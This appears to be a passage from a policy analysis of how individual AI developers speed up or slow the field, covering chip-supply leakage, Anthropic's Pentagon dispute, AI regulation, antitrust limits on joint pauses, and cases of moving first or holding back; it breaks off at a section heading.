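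### If one large buyer stopped

Suppose that a buyer with a share *s* of total demand cancels its orders, and that demand was *D* times supply beforehand. Suppliers have unsold chips only if the remaining demand, D × (1 − s), is less than 1. The buyer's share therefore has to be larger than

s = 1 − 1/D

SK hynix's customers want at least twice as much memory as it can supply, so *D* is at least 2, and a buyer's exit would leave memory unsold only if that buyer accounted for more than half of demand. True demand may be lower, because buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. If it is only 1.5 times supply, the threshold falls to a third. The exit of a buyer with 15% of demand would leave memory unsold only if true demand exceeded supply by less than about 18%.

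Much of the demand appears to be real. After finishing their long-term contracts, North American cloud companies ordered still more server memory in the third quarter of 2026, which pushed up prices (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). Makers of personal computers and phones were struggling to absorb the higher prices and would presumably take some of the supply a departing AI company released. In the first year or two, others would probably take nearly all of a departing developer's chips.

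How they would use the chips is less certain. Suppose OpenAI closed and its 1.74 million H100-equivalents went to everyone else in proportion to what they already had. The other four developers in the table would get about 540,000, along with many of OpenAI's users, whom OpenAI had been serving with about 870,000. If all the users moved to those four, the four would have less left for research than before. If the four outbid everyone else and got all of OpenAI's chips, they could serve all its users and still have 870,000 left over, as many as OpenAI had used for research. Anthropic's willingness to pay so much for Colossus suggests that the outcome would be closer to the second case.

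A developer that stopped only its research and kept its leases would have more say over who used its chips. It could sublet them to a rival, as SpaceX did, or use them for safety research and its existing customers. At OpenAI's 2026 budget, with the same even split between research and serving users, keeping the research half away from competitors would cost about $25 billion a year. Rivals couldn't get those particular chips while the leases lasted.

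Over five years, suppliers would also respond by building less. Economists usually describe this with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in a quantity when its price changes by 1%. If ε is the elasticity for the remaining buyers' demand (ignoring its minus sign) and σ the elasticity for supply, the share of the cancelled purchases that other buyers take over is approximately

L = ε / (ε + σ)

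In the short run, the supply elasticity σ is close to zero, so leakage is close to 100%. If, for illustration, the supply and demand elasticities are both 1 after five years, leakage falls to 50%. If supply is three times as responsive as demand, it falls to 25%, about the average leakage for carbon emissions.

None of this moves the date of a given level of world computing power by very much. When the total triples every year, losing 15% of it outright, with no leakage at all, costs less than two months:

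12 × ln(1 / 0.85) / ln(3) ≈ 1.8 months

With 50% leakage, the loss is less than a month. With no leakage, a company with 40% of the world's computing power could cause a delay of five and a half months.

The larger risk to the trend is that a withdrawal would frighten investors. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI and that a record third of American wealth is in the same shares. If a leading developer stopped because it thought its models were too dangerous to sell, lenders might question the value of their other AI investments. Suppose yearly growth in spending fell from 70% to 35% while chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate. After three years, the industry would be buying half as much new computing power as it otherwise would have, a far bigger effect than one developer's own orders could have. But investors might equally decide that the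 remaining companies had a better chance of winning and fund them instead.

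## Governments as regulators and customers

A government can restrict what every developer does, and as a customer it can ask for things a developer would prefer not to supply. Developers lobby governments, advise them and sometimes refuse their requests. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the best evidence so far of how much a refusal achieves when other companies sell something similar.

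### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), drawing on the later court opinion, reports that he met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept.

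Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He argued that the law on surveillance was out of date, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he allowed that such weapons might one day be critical for defence.

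Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, denied that the department wanted to do either thing. He objected to letting "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Common Dreams reported. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier should have a veto. They may also have disagreed about surveillance itself, since the purchases that worried Amodei are lawful.

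The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and also to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as a necessity. The Pentagon went on to apply the label. On 6 March, a week after President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the department's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

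Other developers took the work almost immediately. xAI had already accepted the "any lawful use" standard, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for use on classified networks within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After public criticism, OpenAI tightened the surveillance wording a few days later.

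### How replaceable a supplier is

Claude was already in use for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the classified networks. Even so, the 180-day limit suggests that the Pentagon thought it could do without Claude within six months. That fits how quickly the leading American developers catch up with one another.

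A refusal to supply keeps a capability from a buyer only if every capable supplier refuses. Suppose four developers could do the work and each has a 70% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

and one developer's certain refusal raises it only to 34%. The buyer can also improve its odds by making refusal expensive. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). An example of that kind is aimed at the suppliers who haven't refused yet.

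Anthropic may have influenced the terms of the work more than whether somebody did it. If OpenAI described its contract accurately, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic. The publicity may have helped. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits on its Gemini models during the dispute, and OpenAI revised its terms after people had compared them with Anthropic's. But OpenAI might have asked for limits anyway, and the Pentagon already had a supplier without them because xAI had accepted its terms.

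### The courts and the cost

The government had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to think Claude might be unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the sort of risk the law addressed.

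On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The majority's reasoning matters to every developer because they all build some restrictions into their models. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If the ruling stands, a developer may have to give up some government work to keep control over how its models behave.

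So far Anthropic has been able to afford that. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the quarter of the dispute, and the Pentagon contract was worth less than 1% of the new figure. Claude also topped Apple's American download chart the weekend after the refusal. The larger danger is that other customers leave. Anthropic told investors it might suffer "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised companies with Pentagon contracts to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A developer that sold mostly to the government or its contractors would have found it much harder to refuse.

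### Rules for every developer

As a customer, the Pentagon could only punish Anthropic for its choice, whereas a regulator can take the choice away. A developer also loses less by complying with a regulator's rule if the rule binds its rivals too.

| Rule | What a developer no longer decides alone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether to assess and reduce serious risks from its largest models, and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
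| California's SB 53 | Whether to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House vetting plan | Formally nothing, but up to 30 days of its release schedule if it takes part | Final since August 2026, and voluntary |
| US export controls on chips | Whether it can buy or rent the best chips, if it is Chinese | Extended in November 2026 to large rentals outside China |
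| US export controls on models | Who may use a finished model | No longer applied to Anthropic's two models, but available for use again |
| Chinese export controls | Whether it can transfer listed technologies abroad | Some AI technologies have needed a licence since 2020 |

None of the three laws at the top of the table requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. They mostly require it to have a safety process and tell others about it. SB 53 requires a kind of safety policy that developers had first adopted voluntarily. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. At $45 billion a year, which Anthropic was reportedly nearing in May, that would be about $1.35 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in about every 12 minutes at the same rate. For a company of this size, SB 53 works mainly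 by giving the public and the courts a standard to hold it to.

The EU can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A developer could avoid this by not selling in Europe, but it would lose revenue that matters to its investors.

In 2020, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave the government a say over whether ByteDance could sell TikTok to an American buyer. A Chinese developer may therefore control what it builds but still need the state's consent to sell the underlying technology abroad.

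### Ten days in June

The White House plan began with an executive order of 2 June 2026 that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

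Ten days later the government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Miller (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

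A government can switch off a developer's best product in an evening, which rivals, suppliers and investors can't do. After those 18 days, a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review had reason to consider what officials might do if it declined. OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6 that summer also suggests officials had more control over launches than the order gave them.

The review could affect the race between developers, because 30 days is more than half of a typical stay in first place. If all the leading American companies wait equally, their order doesn't change, but developers that don't wait gain on them. The plan exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for another 30 days, its public lead over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would have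 been 34 days instead of 64. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a developer can run its own final tests while the government runs its review.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because the White House finalised the plan in August without publishing it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies have read it, while most open-source developers have had to guess what it says. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects more generally to relying on trust in institutions where verifiable evidence is possible.

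### What developers do to the rules

Developers have spent heavily to influence these rules, though far less than they spend on chips. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million. Campaign funding is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. The donation was less than 0.1% of the annualised revenue Anthropic reached a month later.

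Some of this money cancels out because the two groups back opposing candidates. But a company that gave nothing would leave the other side unopposed, so political spending is also a race that no company can easily quit.

New York's law shows how much a bill can change after a legislature passes it. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The industry lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's, without the ban and with a maximum fine of $3 million. Leading the Future later campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

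It is hard to credit a change in regulation to one company. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI argued to officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk systems, and the final Act put such models under separate rules. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so the result might have been the same without OpenAI. A developer's position probably matters most when it differs from the others'. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, which made it harder for opponents to claim that no frontier developer could accept the bill. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

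Developers also ask for rules that bind their competitors. Anthropic has long argued for strict controls on chip exports to China. Its national security argument is sincere, but the controls also slow its Chinese rivals. Amodei counters that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. A developer can have both motives, and legislators have few independent experts to help them judge whether its advice is good or merely serves its own interests.

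In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI. One company can get such an idea discussed, but it needs its rivals or a government to give the standards any force. The companies would presumably supply much of the expertise, which would make the standards more workable but also help the largest developers shape them to suit themselves. A standards body would have a legal advantage, because American law gives organisations that write standards some protection from antitrust damages, although that protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part.

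### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement to do so might be illegal under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se" and don't consider the justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

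Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies, so it doesn't apply to a developer that pauses alone. This is why OpenAI could pause training in 2026 without seeking legal advice about coordinating with rivals.

If one of five developers stops selling new models, its customers can go to the other four. If all five stop, the customers have nowhere else to go, and the companies can charge more for their existing models. Like a cartel, a joint pause works because no competitor is left to fill the gap. This is awkward for safety, since lower leakage makes a pause both more effective at slowing the field and more like the collusion that antitrust law is meant to prevent.

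Safety may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials do not.

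### Four ways to pause

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a five-step scheme, which comes in four versions. First, frontier models are tested for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers hear of the failure and pause similar work. The developer and any outside experts then investigate and add safeguards. Work resumes only once the models meet a safety threshold.

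| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because each developer decides for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate |
| Pausing requirements | A law, which a regulator enforces | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

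Voluntary pausing is the legally safest form of coordinated pausing that developers could adopt without a new law, but it is also the weakest. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any other form, since a single developer that ignored public pressure might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract to pause is stronger, though a developer could still pay the penalty instead of pausing.

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising. One organisation would apply the same tests to every developer and could check compliance because it would have access to the models. If each developer hired its own auditor, a developer that had fallen behind might even want a pause so that it could catch up. Alaga and Schuett say they aren't antitrust experts, but they suppose that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the legal problem. Felstead is less confident, because one company's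 failed test would still stop another company's work. His concern has a precedent in a 2015 ruling, in which an appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers even though it had signed a separate contract with each of them. A court might well see an auditor differently, because Apple stood to profit from higher prices and an auditor would not profit from a pause.

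Felstead's most troubling point is that the terms that would make companies keep to a pause would also help a plaintiff. Duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating are evidence that an agreement exists and of what it requires. Companies that wanted to stay out of court would be tempted to omit these terms, and would then have little reason to trust one another.

The same problem affects conditional commitments. A developer that announces it will pause if others do has made an offer, which isn't an agreement by itself. But if two rivals publicly reply that they will do the same, and all three then pause, a plaintiff could argue that they had an agreement.

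The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. By June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. New guidance could describe the kind of pause that officials would judge under the rule of reason, although it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at defined capability thresholds. That would remove most of the antitrust problem, but the government would then decide when to pause instead of the developers.

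## When one AI developer moved first

A joint pause requires an agreement, an auditor or a new law, but a developer can move first on its own. OpenAI moved first with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, Meta with its Llama models in 2023, and Anthropic with a written safety policy later that year. In each case, others were already working on something similar.

### OpenAI's bet on scale

On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. The method was mostly the same, but OpenAI was betting that a much larger model would have new abilities. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the consensus among researchers at first was "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Excitement grew only when people with access to the model began posting what it could do.

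In an earlier essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern had argued that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build GPT-3 but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Google could easily have afforded it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of GPT-3 and eight similar models, estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on the final training run and $49 million on computing in total. The study concludes that what Google and DeepMind lacked was knowledge of how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size.

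The study's author, Ben Cottier, also estimated how early GPT-3 was. In Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, he combines three figures. The average trend in training compute would have reached GPT-3's level 25 months later. But leading models often use ten times as much compute as the average, and allowing for that cuts the figure to two months. A researcher who had trained large language models thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in the same direction about a year early. Cottier gives these figures weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

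0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

His 90% interval runs from 5 to 17 months, and he says it should probably be wider. The figure he trusts most is only two months, so the average depends heavily on how much weight the other two figures get. He also guesses that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with scale, six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either, with an interval from 1 to 18 months.

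Rivals were closer to matching GPT-3 than their public models suggested. By January 2020, Google had trained a chatbot called Meena using more than a third of GPT-3's compute. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". In October 2020, Gwern observed that nobody had released anything close to GPT-3, and predicted that rivals would be too stubborn to try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. Over the next two months, DeepMind trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3.

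Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, has said that conviction was the missing piece in getting large neural networks to work. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a few people's unpopular choice brought GPT-3 forward by a few months to a year and a half. They also had a strategic reason to gamble. Gwern points out that OpenAI had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. Another small laboratory would have had the same reason.

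However, these estimates all assume that GPT-2 already existed. Nvidia based its 2019 model, Megatron, heavily on GPT-2, and several of GPT-3's later rivals used Nvidia's code. If the few people behind the first GPT models had chosen another project in 2018, everyone else would have had less to build on, and the delay might have been much longer than a year.

### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gwern describes it as a somewhat improved version of an earlier OpenAI model with a more convenient web interface. Google had announced a comparable system, LaMDA, in May 2021 but still hadn't opened it to the general public. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Google's leaders told a staff meeting soon after ChatGPT's release that a company of its size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational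 risk".

That caution didn't last long. Google's management declared a "code red" and moved several teams to AI, as City AM recalled in *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. In an internal memo seen by CNBC, Google told the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over other projects. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google launched a test version of its chatbot, Bard, as Bove reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023).

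Google could not have built such a system from nothing in ten weeks. Fortune (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors the company had been preparing since early 2022. He later said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). That estimate is probably too short, because Google had already kept LaMDA from the public for 18 months and Pichai has an interest in making the company look nearly ready. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, says the company was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things (Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*).

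ChatGPT also changed what Google worked on. By Gwern's account, Pichai merged Google's two main AI laboratories and told DeepMind to concentrate on a ChatGPT competitor, which became Gemini. This ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model trained to play games, control robots and handle text. Before ChatGPT, Gwern predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and he now calls this his most important wrong prediction. But he thinks GPT-4 might have caused the same panic even without ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT started the race only that much sooner.

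### Did the money follow?

Executives noticed ChatGPT quickly. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of sentences about AI in companies' earnings calls rose more than fivefold after its release in late 2022. Investment was slower to respond. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, corporate investment in AI companies fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $253 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023. It recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and jumped to $582 billion in 2025.

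About three-quarters of the fall in investment in 2023 came from a drop in mergers and acquisitions, while private investment fell only from $113 billion to $104 billion. Investment was already falling before ChatGPT's release and might have fallen further without it. The figures also leave out what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on their own data centres.

Chip sales show a much clearer jump. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. If it had grown 2.5-fold in 2023 as well, reaching the same level would have taken longer by

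12 × ln(6 / 2.5) / ln(2.5) ≈ 11 months

ChatGPT probably accounts for only part of those 11 months. GPT-4 came out in the same year, and Nvidia was selling a much better chip, the H100.

The surge is hard to see in the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that the compute used to train leading models grew about 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. It finds no clear acceleration, though it can't rule one out. The rate since 2020 has been about the same, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have changed it. Many of the extra chips presumably went to serving the new users. ChatGPT may still have kept the trend going by helping to fund training runs, whose costs were rising about 3.5-fold a year.

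### Llama

Meta's Llama models affected how widely AI spread more than how fast the frontier moved. Few people had the hardware to run the large open-weight models that came before them. Meta had shared OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, with approved researchers in May 2022, and two other groups soon released models of similar size that were easier to obtain. In February 2023, Meta's researchers reported that a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests.

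Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. By 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software for running the models on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, made by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca cost them less than $600 because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, and OpenAI had paid for the model that wrote the examples.

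In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and companies began building products on it. Two of the original LLaMA researchers had already left to help found Mistral. DeepSeek later used Llama models as the base for two of the smaller versions of R1.

If Meta had kept LLaMA to itself, the public would probably have had something similar within months. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi began training Falcon 40B, a strong open-weight model, in December 2022, before Meta announced LLaMA, and released it in May 2023. But by then many programmers had already built their tools around Meta's models. Without LLaMA, they might have standardised on Falcon or waited for something smaller.

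### A safety policy that others copied

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Under such a policy, a company lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and promises stronger protections before it goes further. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023.

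OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, on 18 December. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days after that, 16 companies at the AI summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

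| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
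| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine elements, but only three of the other nine companies' frameworks do. Every company copied the elements that were easy to adopt, but fewer copied those that might force them to stop work or show that they should. Some of the wording is also weaker, such as xAI's description of procedures that it "may utilize". Cohere's framework is mostly about problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories with no published framework, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI).

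In September 2025, California's SB 53 made the practice a legal duty. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer still chooses the thresholds, so the law doesn't restore everything that companies left out when they copied Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for this spread. METR supplied the idea and could have looked for another company to try it. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI said then that it was working on one. The Seoul commitments later set the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, as a deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the days before it, which suggests the deadline mattered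 more to them than Anthropic's example did.

Anthropic probably had more influence on what the policies contained than on whether they existed. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that these frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Without Anthropic, OpenAI or another company would probably have published a policy within a year, but it might have left out the conditions for stopping, which would have given legislators a weaker example.

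Other companies may also copy Anthropic when it weakens its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Why acceleration spreads more easily

Google responded to ChatGPT within ten weeks. More than two years after Anthropic's policy, a third of the published frameworks still had no conditions for halting development. Incentives explain most of the difference. If Google had ignored ChatGPT, it might have lost its search business. A company that ignores a rival's promise to halt development loses little, and may gain customers if the rival ever does halt. A single developer can therefore speed up or redirect the field more easily than slow it. Safety practices can spread too, but mainly when they take little money or effort, or when a government requires them.

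Rivals copied all of these famous first moves, but they don't copy every first move. For example, DeepMind's Gato didn't start a race to build general-purpose agents, and Gemini replaced it.

Even when rivals do follow, it is easy to give the first mover too much credit. Adding Cottier's 11 months for GPT-3 to the 11 months from the chip surge may overstate how far behind the field would have been by 2024 if OpenAI had done neither. The total is almost two years, but part of the second delay might have overlapped with the first, and rivals would have had longer to make the same discoveries. Before OpenAI existed, leading models' training compute was already growing about fivefold per year. Other companies might have kept up that pace without OpenAI, or the trend might have continued only because some company kept making an unusually large bet, and the steady growth is consistent with both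 explanations.

OpenAI's o1 is a better candidate for a first move that changed the rate of progress, although rivals would probably have made the same change within about a year. Epoch AI finds that its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use reasoning.

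## When one AI developer held back

Holding something back puts little pressure on rivals, so its effect is harder to see than that of a launch like ChatGPT's. For each case, it helps to ask what the developer withheld and for how long, what it lost by doing so, whether rivals slowed down, carried on or sped up, and how soon another developer matched the withheld capability.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

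On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. The delay did OpenAI little harm because it had no product to sell, though some researchers accused it of chasing publicity.

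Two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the full-sized model after 189 days, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. In October, while OpenAI was still holding back GPT-2, Google released T5, which had up to 11 billion parameters and was about seven times larger. Anyone could download it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may not have prevented much harm, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in February.

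Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. It released Claude about 11 months later, on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and won users who might otherwise have used Claude.

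Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude could have delayed the chatbot race by at most seven or eight months, the time between Claude's training and ChatGPT's release. The real delay was probably shorter. Anthropic would have needed time to turn its model into a product, and a chatbot from a little-known start-up might not have alarmed Google. Rivals also couldn't follow Anthropic's example, because it didn't explain its decision publicly until the following March.

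In both cases someone else caught up before the developer stopped waiting. But Anthropic waited until the gap had narrowed, so the length of its 11-month wait depended partly on how fast its rivals were moving.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public and gave access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The organisations included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, which is one of Anthropic's closest rivals.

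Anthropic was trying to slow the spread of a capability it had already built, and it kept developing and using the model itself. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, it released Fable 5, which has about the same general capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos and quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, calling the company "deliberately more conservative" with it. The restriction had no obvious effect on Anthropic's revenue, which kept growing quickly that spring.

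OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's general capability within 16 days, when it released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. It is less clear when OpenAI matched the model's hacking skills, but it had probably done so by the summer, when officials delayed GPT-5.6 because they judged it similar to Anthropic's restricted models.

Open-weight models matter more here because nobody can monitor or cut off a criminal who runs one privately. If their usual lag of four to seven months in hacking skills applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November, with the later end more likely for long attacks. Project Glasswing therefore gave defenders perhaps several months before most attackers had a comparable tool. The benefit depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time.

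Governments also acted. The White House issued its order on voluntary testing eight weeks after the April announcement, and the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic's caution in April did not prevent the export controls, but its dispute with the Pentagon makes the company a poor guide to how officials would treat another developer.

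### OpenAI's pause in August

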